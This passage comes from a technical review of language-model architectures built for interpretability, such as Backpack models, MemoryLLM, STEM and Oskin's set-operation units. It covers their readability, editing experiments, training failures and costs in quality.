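| 5% to 15% | About 0.8 |
| Over 15% | More than 2 |

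The correlation between a component's share and the effect of deleting it is 0.60, so the share explains only about 36% of the variation in that effect. The share is better for separating important components from minor ones than for predicting the effect of a particular deletion. The deletions are still valuable evidence because they measure the total effect, whereas the names come from direct contributions and would match those contributions whatever the total effect was.

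A write vector alone is much less specific. Its list typically narrows the tokens the component helps to predict to only about a seventh of the vocabulary, or some 7,000 tokens in GPT-2. According to Oskin, what a component contributes depends about equally on its weights and on when it is active. For example, units of measurement and Italian cities might both rank highly on a neuron's list. If the neuron were active only in recipes, it would often help to predict "grams" but almost never "Milan".

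Behaviour-based names rarely cover neurons in the early layers, because those neurons act mainly through later components. In the last layer, 95% of feed-forward neurons contributed to enough predictions to be candidates for a name, but only 1% or 2% did in the first few layers. The logit lens is also least reliable in those layers.

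## Models whose contributions can be listed token by token

An ordinary transformer component is hard to read because its activation depends on the whole context and later layers respond to its output. Some designs avoid one or both problems by making part of the model depend on a single token. Because the vocabulary is finite, researchers can compute that part's output once for every token and store the results in a table. Such a table can't cover the rest of the model, which still depends on context.

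### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, proposed an alternative to the transformer that gives every vocabulary token several sense vectors, 16 in most of their models. A token has the same sense vectors wherever it occurs. To predict what follows position $i$, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

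where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$ and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight. A separate transformer computes the weights from the whole prefix. No weight is negative, and for each sense number the weights sum to one over the positions.

The unembedding then turns $o_i$ into logits, with no normalisation in between. Because it is linear, the logit of token $t$ is

$$U_t \cdot o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\,\big(U_t \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

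The product in brackets depends only on the sense and on $t$, and context changes only the weight in front of it. Unlike a neuron's activation, the weight cannot be negative, so it never reverses the order of the promoted tokens. No later layer can change the vector before it reaches the unembedding. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, describe the scores as the sense's meaning and the weight as its importance.

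Suppose the four-token model from the earlier sections is a Backpack with two senses per token, and the prefix is "the dog". The last four columns give each sense's fixed scores.

| Sense | Vector | Weight | dog | cat | run | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", sense 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 2 | 1.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "dog", sense 1 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| "the", sense 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
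| "dog", sense 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Logit** | | | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.5 |

Each logit is the weighted sum of its column. "Run" comes first because sense 1 of "dog" contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to its logit. In another sentence that sense might have a weight of 0.1, but it would still favour "run" over "cat". Deleting the sense here lowers the logit of "run" by exactly 1.6. The network that sets the weights doesn't take the sense vectors as input, so it cannot compensate for the deletion the way later layers of an ordinary transformer often do.

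With GPT-2's vocabulary and 16 senses per token, a Backpack has 804,112 sense vectors. A full table of their scores would have about 40 billion entries, so in practice people look at the highest-scoring words. For "science", one sense promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and another "settled". The same sense number often has a similar role for different tokens. Sense 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", and sense 3 promotes likely next words, such as "cutter" for "pizza". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the roles are similar because one small network generates all the sense vectors from the token embeddings. They also point out that each sense has a score for every token, so the top words show only a small part of what it does, and that senses of short word fragments are hard to interpret.

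### Editing a sense

A sense has the same effect per unit of weight everywhere, so editing it once should have a predictable effect in every context. Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of many profession words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", promotes the stereotypical pronoun. To measure this bias, they used prompts containing one profession word and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack's average ratio was 4.34. Deleting sense 10 of the profession word reduced it to 2.88, and learning how much of that sense to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16.

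In a comparable transformer, removing a he–she direction from the profession word's embedding reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. That comparison favours the Backpack because its edit acts just before the output, while the transformer's edit acts at the input, before all the layers.

Hewitt and colleagues also replaced the part of each "MacBook" sense that promotes "Apple" with one that promotes "HP". In the samples they showed, the model then wrote about MacBooks as HP products. They did not measure how often this works.

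A follow-up, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024), chooses the senses automatically. Given one sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", the method picks about ten senses that receive more weight there than in ordinary text, and trains only those. The researchers then tested whether the model got the fact right in longer, more natural passages, while limiting how much its loss on general text could rise. The table shows the average improvement over six tasks, in percentage points.

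| Allowed rise in loss | Training all parameters | LoRA, a low-rank update | Training senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Most of the gain under the strictest limit came from pronoun bias and verb agreement. Scores on facts about capitals rose by 2.6 points, while scores on facts about recent people and events barely rose. Under the looser limits, the edits also somewhat affected cases where they should not apply.

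Hewitt, Chen and colleagues also applied the edits to GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters and no senses, by adding the difference between the edited and original Backpacks' logits to GPT-J's own. Under the strictest limit, this improved GPT-J by 4.1 points, while training GPT-J with LoRA improved it by 1.0. Under the loosest limit, the method did worse than either way of training GPT-J directly.

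### Quality, size and the unread network

The largest English Backpack has 170 million parameters. A transformer the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, computes the weights on the senses, and nearly all of the other 46 million parameters generate the senses. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same text.

| Test | Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M |
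|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Grammatical judgements (BLiMP) | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack needs 37% more parameters for about the same perplexity, and it is clearly worse on grammar. A 170-million-parameter transformer would be a stricter comparison, and would probably do better than the smaller transformer. The Chinese Backpack that Sun and Hewitt trained had 134 million parameters and a perplexity of 9.18, against 8.87 for a transformer with 104 million. It was also harder to train, which they attribute to the missing normalisation in the sum of senses, the same feature that makes the contributions exact.

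Using fewer senses per token would shorten the table but make the model worse. In a smaller Backpack, perplexity was 24.1 with 64 senses per token, 26.0 with 16 and 38.6 with one.

Nearly three quarters of the parameters belong to the network that sets the weights. This network is an ordinary transformer, so finding out why it gives one sense a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2 would require the methods of the earlier sections. The table of senses shows that "run" came first because of a particular sense of "dog", but not what in the context made that sense important.

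In principle, this network could do nearly all of the model's computation. Hewitt and colleagues note that if there are at least as many independent sense vectors as dimensions, a sufficiently complex network could treat them as an arbitrary set of building blocks. A prefix of 48 different tokens supplies 768 sense vectors, as many as the model has dimensions, although the limits on the weights rule out some combinations. The sum would still be exact, but the individual senses need not mean anything. The evidence that the senses are readable therefore comes from experiments, on models of up to 170 million parameters. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger sizes.

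### Feed-forward layers that read only the token

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, published by Apple in February, keep the transformer's residual stream and change what its feed-forward blocks read. Each block takes the token's original embedding $x_0$ instead of the contextual state, after a normalisation specific to its layer:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell) + \text{FFN}_\ell(x_0)$$

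The block in layer 10 therefore writes the same vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. After training, one can run every block once on every token in the vocabulary and replace the blocks with a table of their outputs. The largest model has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 2,048 numbers in its residual stream, so its table has 6.3 billion numbers and takes 12.6 GB at 16 bits per number. The table is about eight times the size of the feed-forward weights that generate it, but it can stay in ordinary storage while the model fetches only the rows it needs.

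We can also list every token that activates a neuron, without searching through text for examples, because the neuron has one activation for each token in the vocabulary. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the neurons they activate in the first layer and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

A row of the table is still a vector, so finding which tokens it promotes requires applying the final normalisation and the unembedding, as for any write vector. In a Backpack, the result is a sense's whole effect on the logits. In MemoryLLM, the table records exactly what the feed-forward blocks write, but the result is only the direct effect, because attention heads in later layers read the row and can cancel it, move it to another position or transform it. Later feed-forward blocks read only embeddings and can't respond to the row, so the frame can change in fewer ways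 than in an ordinary transformer.

The design also limits what these blocks can promote directly, because their combined output at the last position depends only on the last token. After "It was the best of times, it was the", they add the same vector as after any other "the", so they cannot single out "worst" the way the feed-forward blocks in Oskin's conventional model did. Attention would have to do that, using the earlier positions.

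### What the model loses without context

Jaiswal and colleagues trained the models below on 50 billion tokens. Active parameters exclude the feed-forward blocks that a lookup table can replace. C4 is web text, and Wikitext-2 is text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
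| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| Standard | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

MemoryLLM's perplexity on C4 is 12% higher than that of a standard model of the same total size, a difference in loss of about 0.11 nats per token. Even the larger MemoryLLM is worse than the 737-million-parameter standard model. MemoryLLM beats a standard model with a similar number of active parameters, but it also uses the contents of its table.

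Jaiswal and colleagues tested what the tables contribute by halving the output of every feed-forward block in the largest model. Accuracy fell from 36% to 11% on LAMBADA and from 52% to 32% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70% to 68%. They conclude that the tables matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. Winogrande, another of their reasoning tests, adds little support because the unchanged model scored 52% and guessing gives 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

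Flex-MemoryLLM gives some of the feed-forward parameters access to context again. If the residual stream has $h$ dimensions, each layer has about $8h^2$ feed-forward parameters. The design moves $h^2$, $2h^2$ or $3h^2$ of them into a linear module that takes the residual stream as input, while the rest still take only the token embedding. After 150 billion training tokens, a $3h^2$ model with 1,208 million total parameters, 704 million of them active, came close to the perplexity of a standard model of the same total size. It also beat the standard model with 737 million parameters.

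The improvement uses up most of the savings. Jaiswal and colleagues measured memory and speed on one A100 GPU, and the speed measurements include loading table rows from storage.

| Model, 1,208M parameters in total | Memory in use | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5 GB | 21.5 ms |
| Flex-MemoryLLM, $3h^2$ | 7.8 GB | 21.5 ms |
| Flex-MemoryLLM, $h^2$ | 7.0 GB | 18.8 ms |
| MemoryLLM | 6.0 GB | 14.4 ms |

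MemoryLLM is a third faster than the standard model, but the version that nearly matches the standard model's quality saves only memory. That version is also less readable, because the linear module's output varies with context, so it can't be listed in a table of tokens.

Storage is a smaller problem. Rounding MemoryLLM's table entries to 4 bits reduces the table to 3.15 GB and raises perplexity on Wikitext-2 only from 24.35 to 24.44. A few tokens also account for most text, so a model can keep their rows in fast memory. *STAPLE* (2026), which adds token tables to already-trained models, serves about 80% of lookups from a cache holding 5–6% of the vocabulary.

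### Tables that work together with context

Other designs improve on standard models by using a table for only part of what a feed-forward block computes. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, keep a gated neuron's gate, the factor that passes through the smooth curve, and take the other factor from a table:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \sum_u \text{SiLU}(w_u \cdot z)\; T_{t,u}\; c_u$$

Here $t$ is the current token, $T_{t,u}$ is its table entry for neuron $u$, and SiLU is the curve, whose minimum is about −0.28. When the gate is strongly open, the sign of the table entry therefore determines which end of its token list the neuron promotes. The table fixes that sign for each token, but how far the gate opens depends on the context.

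With tables in a third of its layers, a model with 1.41 billion active parameters (6.75 billion in total, including the tables) averaged 56.6% on eight tests, compared with 55.8% for a standard model with 1.50 billion. The result depends on which factor the table replaces. In a smaller model, replacing the gate lowered the average from the standard model's 49.7% to 49.1%, while replacing the other factor, as in the larger model, raised it to 50.9%. The gate needs context to select what is relevant, which may also be why MemoryLLM, where both factors depend only on the token, loses quality.

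Sadhukhan and colleagues also edited facts by swapping rows. They left "Spain" in the prompt but gave the model the table rows for "Germany", and it wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. The input embedding and attention still received "Spain", so the rows evidently carry much of the information the model uses to name the capital. Examples like this show that such edits can work, but not how reliably they do.

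The Apple group's *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, May 2026) makes a different compromise. It keeps the ordinary feed-forward blocks and, at every layer, adds a weighted sum of vectors stored for the current token. The context sets the weights, as in a Backpack. But later layers process the result, and the model can give all the weight to an empty entry, so it doesn't have to do its computation through vectors that can be listed. *L³* (2026) similarly uses the hidden state to combine parameters stored for each token.

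*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) divides the residual stream into a part that only attention updates and a part that only feed-forward blocks update. Its strictest version freezes the first part at the token embeddings, so each token's identity stays exactly readable at every layer and everything the model computes from context goes into the other part.

### Attention heads tied to the vocabulary

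What an attention head writes to the residual stream is often unreadable through the unembedding, but one could require it to be readable. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin tied a head's output to the token-embedding matrix so that it would decode to tokens by design. The output collapsed to a constant that reproduced the overall frequencies of tokens, which is easy to decode but gives no information about the context.

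Oskin attributes the collapse to a shortcut in the gradient, the signal that training follows to reduce the loss. If a head can add a constant $b_t$ directly to the logit of each token $t$, the derivative of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_t} = \mathbb{E}[p_t] - f_t$$

where $\mathbb{E}[p_t]$ is the average probability the model gives the token and $f_t$ is how often the token actually occurs. Suppose three tokens make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a text and an untrained model gives each a third. The gradient then raises the first logit and lowers the other two until the average predictions match the frequencies. This reduces the loss from 1.10 to 0.80 nats without the head using its input at all. Corrections that depend on context differ from position to position, and the head can make them only once it has learned to tell contexts apart.

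This explains why a head would learn the frequencies first, but not why it would stop there. The gradient at individual positions is still not zero, and a head that used its input could reduce the loss further. The head may have stopped because the model's other components were already making the context-dependent predictions. Another possible reason is that the failed design also passed the head's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid curve is almost flat near both ends of that range, so a head whose outputs reach them receives very little gradient. If that was the reason, the tie to the vocabulary may not have caused the failure, or not by itself.

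Backpacks are evidence against a general rule, because their senses specialise even though they go straight to the unembedding and receive the same kind of gradient. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues show that training moves a sense towards the unembedding row of the correct word and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The senses probably specialise because a Backpack has no other route to the output. If they were all the same constant, the model could do no better than predict from token frequencies. Name movers in GPT-2 small also write vectors that decode to the correct name, although the design doesn't require it.

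Oskin gives no separate measurements for the collapsed design, and the paper's other language models each come from a single training run at 125 million parameters. Oskin's earlier papers kept some conventional units in every feed-forward layer because layers made only of logical operations did not train. That earlier failure depended on the details of the design, since a revised version in *Through the Looking Glass* trains without any conventional units. One could test the shortcut explanation by giving the model a separate constant for each logit, starting at the logarithm of the token's frequency, so that a tied head would gain nothing by learning the frequencies. Oskin instead left what the heads write unrestricted and limited what they detect.

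## Models whose units compute named operations

An ordinary neuron's write vector may decode to clear tokens, but the neuron's design doesn't show which input features it combined or how. Several groups have changed the unit to make part of this visible.

### Sparser units, codes and products

Softmax linear units, introduced in 2022, change only the activation function. They multiply each number in a layer by its softmax weight among all the layer's numbers, which favours the largest and shrinks the rest. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, this makes more neurons interpretable at first glance with little loss in performance, but it can hide features. The change doesn't show how a neuron combines its inputs.

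Codebook features (2023) make a model represent its hidden states with a small set of learned codes. A reader can see which codes the model used on an input and find other passages that use the same codes, but the computation that selected those codes is as opaque as before.

Bilinear layers, which Pearce and colleagues studied in 2025, drop the activation function and multiply two dot products. If $d$ is the direction that raises a chosen token's logit, the amount the whole layer adds along it is

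$$\sum_u (d \cdot c_u)(w_u \cdot z)(v_u \cdot z) = z^{\top} Q z = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot z)^2$$

where $w_u$ and $v_u$ are the unit's two input directions, $Q$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. One can therefore find the input directions that raise or lower a token without running any text. The directions still need names, and the products are ambiguous. An activation of 6 could come from 2 × 3 or from −2 × −3, so it doesn't show whether both features are present or both are strongly reversed.

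*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaces each feed-forward block with movement between 128 learned landmarks, so researchers can see where a token's state starts and where it goes. The paper's 82-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 36.6, compared with 26.9 for a conventional model with 103 million parameters.

### "A and B", "A and not B"

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, keeps the product of a bilinear unit but limits both factors to the range from 0 to 1:

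$$A = \sigma(w^a \cdot z), \qquad B = \sigma(w^b \cdot z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. $B$ expresses how far a feature is present, so $1 - B$ expresses how far it is absent. The unit has two activations, $AB$ for "A and B" and $A(1-B)$ for "A and not B". With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.2$, "A and B" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "A and not B" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each activation scales its own write vector, so the unit adds

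$$0.18\,c_{\text{and}} + 0.72\,c_{\text{not}} = A\,\big[B\,c_{\text{and}} + (1-B)\,c_{\text{not}}\big]$$

$A$ sets how much the unit writes, and $B$ sets the mix of the two write vectors. Neither activation can be negative, so the top of each vector's token list is always the end that the unit promotes, unlike in a gated neuron. The design doesn't restrict the write vectors.

The two activations always add up to $A$, as 0.18 and 0.72 add up to 0.9. A unit therefore supplies one free feature and one product, while two ordinary neurons with the same number of parameters supply two free features. Oskin thinks this explains a weakness in grammar. A 125-million-parameter model with a quarter of its feed-forward budget in set units had a perplexity of 19.11, close to a conventional model's 19.00, but scored 78.8% on the BLiMP grammar test, against 80.7%. After a second pass through the training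 data, the scores were 79.0% and 82.3%. Some of the largest losses were on words such as "any" and "ever", which often depend on a negation, even though the units have negation built in. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Training can leave the operation unused

The design guarantees that each unit computes the formula, but not that both inputs affect its output. If $B$ stays at 0.5, both activations equal $A/2$, and the unit behaves like an ordinary neuron with one input. This is largely what happened in the quarter-set model, where 221 of the 257 active units in the first layer had a $B$ that hardly varied when $A$ was high. Oskin found fewer than ten units in the whole model that clearly used two inputs. In one of them, $A$ was high for frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma, and $B$ separated these from content words such as "Nintendo".

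The two-input logic also weakened during training, with the average of $AB$ in the first layer falling from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the data. But Oskin trained small networks of the same units on a different task that suits products, deciding whether a string of seven to nine bits contains an odd number of ones. The share of units using both inputs jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% when these networks learned the task. How much logic such a unit performs therefore depends on what it is trained to do.

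Oskin then added units that remember a detector's value for a short time:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\; \gamma\,E_{t-1})$$

where $M_t$ is the detector's value at token $t$ and $\gamma$ is a learned rate of forgetting. These brought the BLiMP score up to 81.0% after one pass. One of them has an average detector value of about 0.6 on "more" and "less" and only 0.05 on "than", yet its write vector promotes "than". Someone who described the unit by its write vector alone would be wrong about when it is active. Half of these units lose half their value within about 1.5 tokens, and Oskin argues that this matches the distance between pairs such as "neither" and "nor". The memory isn't needed for "rather than", because the model predicts "than" at "rather" itself. By Oskin's estimate, a person could name what about 2% of this model's parameters do.

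### Attention values between 0 and 1

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin applies the same bound to attention. The simpler version passes each channel of a head's value vector through a sigmoid before the head averages over positions. If a channel is 1 at one position and 0 at all others, and that position has an attention weight of 0.7, the channel's average is 0.7. The other version computes "A and B" and "A and not B" inside the value vector.

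The sigmoid acts on each channel separately, which fixes the channels' axes. In a conventional head these axes are arbitrary. It is therefore reasonable to describe channels one at a time. The output matrix is not tied to the vocabulary, because the version that Oskin tied to it collapsed to a constant. So the sigmoid's bound helps a reader see what a channel detects, but it doesn't make the channel's write vector decode to tokens.

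### How a penalty for indecision produces dead units

A bounded value is easy to read only if it is usually near 0 or 1. Oskin adds up to two penalties to the training loss. One, the sparsity penalty, grows with the value and pushes it towards 0. This would achieve little on an unbounded value, because the model could halve the value and double the matrix that multiplies it. The other, the crispness penalty, is $v(1-v)$, which is largest at $v = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1.

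The best combination of crispness and sparsity penalties depends on the unit. When Oskin bounded every attention head with a plain sigmoid, 59% of channels were crisp and context-dependent with both penalties, compared with 44% to 46% with either one alone. But in heads that compute "A and B", the sparsity penalty pushes both inputs down, so the product almost never becomes active. The share of inputs above 0.9 was 12% to 19% with the crispness penalty alone and below 1% with both.

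Crispness alone can also destroy a unit. Write $m$ for the mean of $v$ over many tokens. The mean of $v^2$ is the variance plus $m^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = m - (\text{var} + m^2) = m(1-m) - \text{var}$$

The table shows this calculation for four made-up channels. The last column gives the variance floor, the fix that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* introduces, before it is multiplied by its weight in the loss.

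| Channel | Mean | Variance | Crispness penalty | Variance floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a tenth of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 on a tenth of tokens, otherwise 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The crispness penalty is zero for both the perfect detector and the channel that is always 0. The channel in the second row can remove its penalty by becoming more decisive or by no longer responding to anything, which is easier. A unit stuck at 0 gets almost no gradient and rarely recovers.

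The paper misleadingly calls the penalty a variance-minimiser. Variance enters the formula with a minus sign, so at a fixed mean, more variance lowers the penalty. The collapse happens because the mean can move to 0 or 1, where a constant output scores as well as a detector.

The variance floor adds a penalty of

$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{var}}{0.003}\right)$$

for each channel, so a dead constant now costs something and a live detector does not. A detector that is active on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099 and escapes the penalty. One that is active on a single token in a thousand has a variance of 0.001 and does not, so the floor discourages very rare detectors.

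### Results from one run at 125 million parameters

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* counts an input or channel as a crisp, context-dependent detector if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of either end and its variance is at least 0.003. The last row of the table describes the paper's main model, in which each feed-forward unit learns its own mixture of a set operation and an ordinary GELU neuron. The conventional model's scores come from Oskin's matched baseline.

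| Model | Feed-forward inputs that qualify | Attention channels that qualify | Perplexity, LAMBADA | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | not defined | not defined | 109.4 | 80.7% |
| Set operations, crispness penalty | 2% | 20% | 240 | 78.2% |
| The same with the variance floor | 25% | 45% | 144 | 81.9% |
| Learned mixture | 78% | 50% | 143 | 80.9% |

The floor clearly repairs the collapse. The 78% is weaker evidence of readability than it looks, because the floor trains the model to meet the same variance threshold that the count uses. Most channels are just above that threshold, and the count can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints of one run. The share of values near 0 or 1 is steadier, at about 90%.

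Each unit in the main model computes a learned mixture that is, on average, 81% set operation and 19% GELU. Only a fifth of the units are more than 90% set operation, so the formula "A and not B" describes a typical unit only approximately.

The readable model matches a conventional model on grammar, but its perplexity is about 30% higher on LAMBADA, which tests the last word of long passages. The paper nevertheless describes its quality as at parity. The readable model's accuracy on LAMBADA was 23.2%, which is close to the conventional model's but lower. Oskin later trained the conventional model from eight random seeds, and the five successful runs scored between 24.8% and 27.4%.

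### Most units detect something, and fewer have names

The set operation specifies how a unit combines $A$ and $B$, but not what they stand for or which tokens the result promotes. In the main model of *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, 78% of the feed-forward inputs qualified as detectors, but only 38.7% of the units (7,131 of 18,432) had write vectors that the logit lens decoded to a recognisable category of words. In attention, only 18 of the 72 heads in the upper six layers were easy to read.

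Some of this gap arises because the logit lens reads middle-layer states in the final layer's frame, which differs from their own. The logit lens decoded these states with 5% to 8% accuracy, and a tuned lens with 30% to 36%. When a unit could qualify through either lens, the share with a recognisable category rose to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one middle layer. A little of the increase probably comes from giving each unit two chances to qualify. But even in a model whose operations are named, a reader needs a separately trained tool to find out what the middle layers write.

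Neither lens could decode the remaining 35% of units. In the last layer, the lenses decoded only about 10% of units. The tuned lens is almost the same as the logit lens there, so a wrong frame can't explain why the rest were unreadable. Those units appear to make small adjustments across many tokens.

Abstract concepts were also spread over many units. Removing any single "A and B" unit barely changed the loss, while removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats per token. When one layer's "A and B" output was removed and only its main directions were restored, four directions recovered 95% of the effect in the first layer, but layers 9 and 10 required about 256. One unit could detect a line break perfectly, but a detector for clause boundaries, active on words such as "But" and "If", was spread over 21 units and did not decode to any token.

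### "Worst" again, with the operations visible

The conventional model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" by adding a superlative vector to a negative one. Oskin ran the same attribution on a model with bounded attention values and partly set-based feed-forward layers. This second model gave "worst" a probability of 0.83, and the units that contributed most had readable lists.

| Unit | Operation and inputs | Promotes | Rank of "worst" |
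|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | determiner and not determiner | "most", "greatest", "best" | 9 |
| Layer 8 | conjunction and negation | "not", "instead", "less" | 39 |

The negation unit makes sense because one of its inputs already detects negation. The superlative unit's formula is exact, but it is hard to see why one determiner detector firing without another should promote "greatest". Oskin agrees that the reason is unclear but values being able to see the operation at all. For this prediction, the write vector explains much more than the operation does, and conventional models also have readable write vectors.

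Oskin summarises the prediction as the intersection of a superlative and a negation, but the units' contributions to the logit add, so no single unit needs to have computed that intersection. Oskin reports that three quarters of the attribution is legible, but that figure counts every attention head as legible, including early ones that write commas and function words. The token "worst" ranked below 1,000th for two of the six largest contributors.

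The later paper with the learned mixture decodes the same prompt with a tuned lens and reports that the relevant computation becomes visible six layers earlier than with the logit lens. A unit in layer 3 promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". The comparison is biased toward the tuned lens, because its readings come from whichever position looked most relevant to the task, while the logit lens readings come from the final position. Neither unit was removed to test whether "worst" depends on it.

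### Edits stay where the unit is active

A unit that is exactly off most of the time should be a good place to edit a model. To test this, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* added a token's embedding to a unit's write vector and scaled the edit until the token rose by a set amount wherever the unit was active. It then measured how much the predictions changed where the unit was inactive.

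| Layers | Change elsewhere, conventional units relative to set units |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 times as large |
| 3–5 | 2.9 times |
| 6–8 | 184 times |
| 9–11 | 52 times |

Over all positions, including those where the unit was active, the conventional edit changed predictions only 1.4 times as much as the edit to a set unit, so set units concentrate the change where they are active rather than reduce it. This follows almost directly from their activations being near zero elsewhere, and the study confirms that crisp activation predicts a local edit. A write vector that decodes to a recognisable category does not predict one, and units with such vectors tended to be slightly worse sites for editing, so readable names and safe editing are separate benefits.

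The study also installed a detector for "king" as $A$ and one for "France" as $B$ in a single unit. Their product reached 0.35 when both words were in the context and was zero otherwise. An ordinary neuron can also do this, contrary to the paper's claim, because $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is active only when both inputs are 1. The set unit therefore makes such an edit easier, but the edit was already possible.

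A further penalty on correlations between units made concepts easier to isolate. It reduced the number of units that had to be edited to change one concept from a median of 562, all active together, to a single unit. However, the share of inputs that qualified as detectors fell from 78% to 62%, so the more editable model was less readable by the paper's measure.

### Runs that failed, and a retest with eight seeds

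Layers made mostly of set operations were hard to train. Oskin trained one model at each proportion, for up to 272,687 steps.

| Share of feed-forward budget in set units | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 25% | Completed |
| 50% | Completed, with a perplexity of 21.6 |
| 75% | Failed at about step 136,000 |
| 90% | Failed at about step 24,000 |
| 95% | Failed at about step 32,000 |
| 100% | Failed at about step 16,000 |

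The failures were sudden. In the 75% model, perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps. Limiting the size of the layers' outputs only delayed the failure, so Oskin suspects that the cause is the weak gradients of sigmoids stuck near 0 or 1.

Oskin could train models with sigmoid values in six or all twelve attention heads per layer, but not in nine. At the point of failure, the three ordinary heads in some early layers were writing vectors more than a hundred times as large as those from the sigmoid heads. Oskin's explanation is that the ordinary heads had to carry everything the bounded sigmoid heads could not express. The measurement comes from about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so it can't separate the cause from the consequences.

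*Through the Looking Glass* removes the limit with an extra training objective. A model made entirely of set operations trained successfully from all eight seeds, with perplexities between 19.23 and 19.43, inside the range of the successful conventional runs. The objective keeps each layer's decoded state perpendicular to the final prediction in the first half of the network and aligns the two in the second half. Oskin doesn't explain why this works. The objective may also make early layers even harder to read with the logit lens, since it pushes their states away from the final prediction.

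The same paper tests whether the set operations make the units readable. Oskin used each unit's weights to predict which of 512 tokens would activate it most, then compared the prediction with the tokens that did. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Unit | Top 8 tokens | Top 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GELU (conventional) | 58.9 | −9.5 |
| Sigmoid, one input | 78.0 | 82.4 |
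| Softplus, one input | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Set operations, input $A$ only | 78.8 | 82.8 |

Ordinary units with a sigmoid or softplus curve did as well as the set operations. Both curves always rise, so a larger dot product always gives a larger activation. GELU falls until its input reaches about −0.75 and then rises. About 60% of the conventional model's inputs lie in the falling part, where a larger dot product gives a smaller activation. The readable models also had bounded attention values, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because substituting softplus for GELU when summarising the conventional model's own recorded inputs removed most of the problem.

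The legible models' advantage in having fewer effective contributors per prediction is also smaller in the retest. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* had counted about 15 in its decorrelated model and 1,200 in a conventional one for a single prediction, the word "than" after "The cat is much bigger". On the net count, over about a hundred predictions per model, the set-operation model's median is 36, not far below the conventional model's 53.

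Oskin is the sole author of all four papers, and only the eight-seed comparison measures how much results vary between runs. It also shows that worse models can look more readable. Every conventional or sigmoid run that failed to reach normal quality scored higher than the successful runs of the same design on predicting a unit's top eight tokens.

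## What each way of reading costs

Someone with a finished model can apply any lens or probe without changing the model, but would have to train a new one to build in readability. For someone about to train a model anyway, the only drawbacks of a readable design are the extra computation and any loss in quality.

### Computing the token lists

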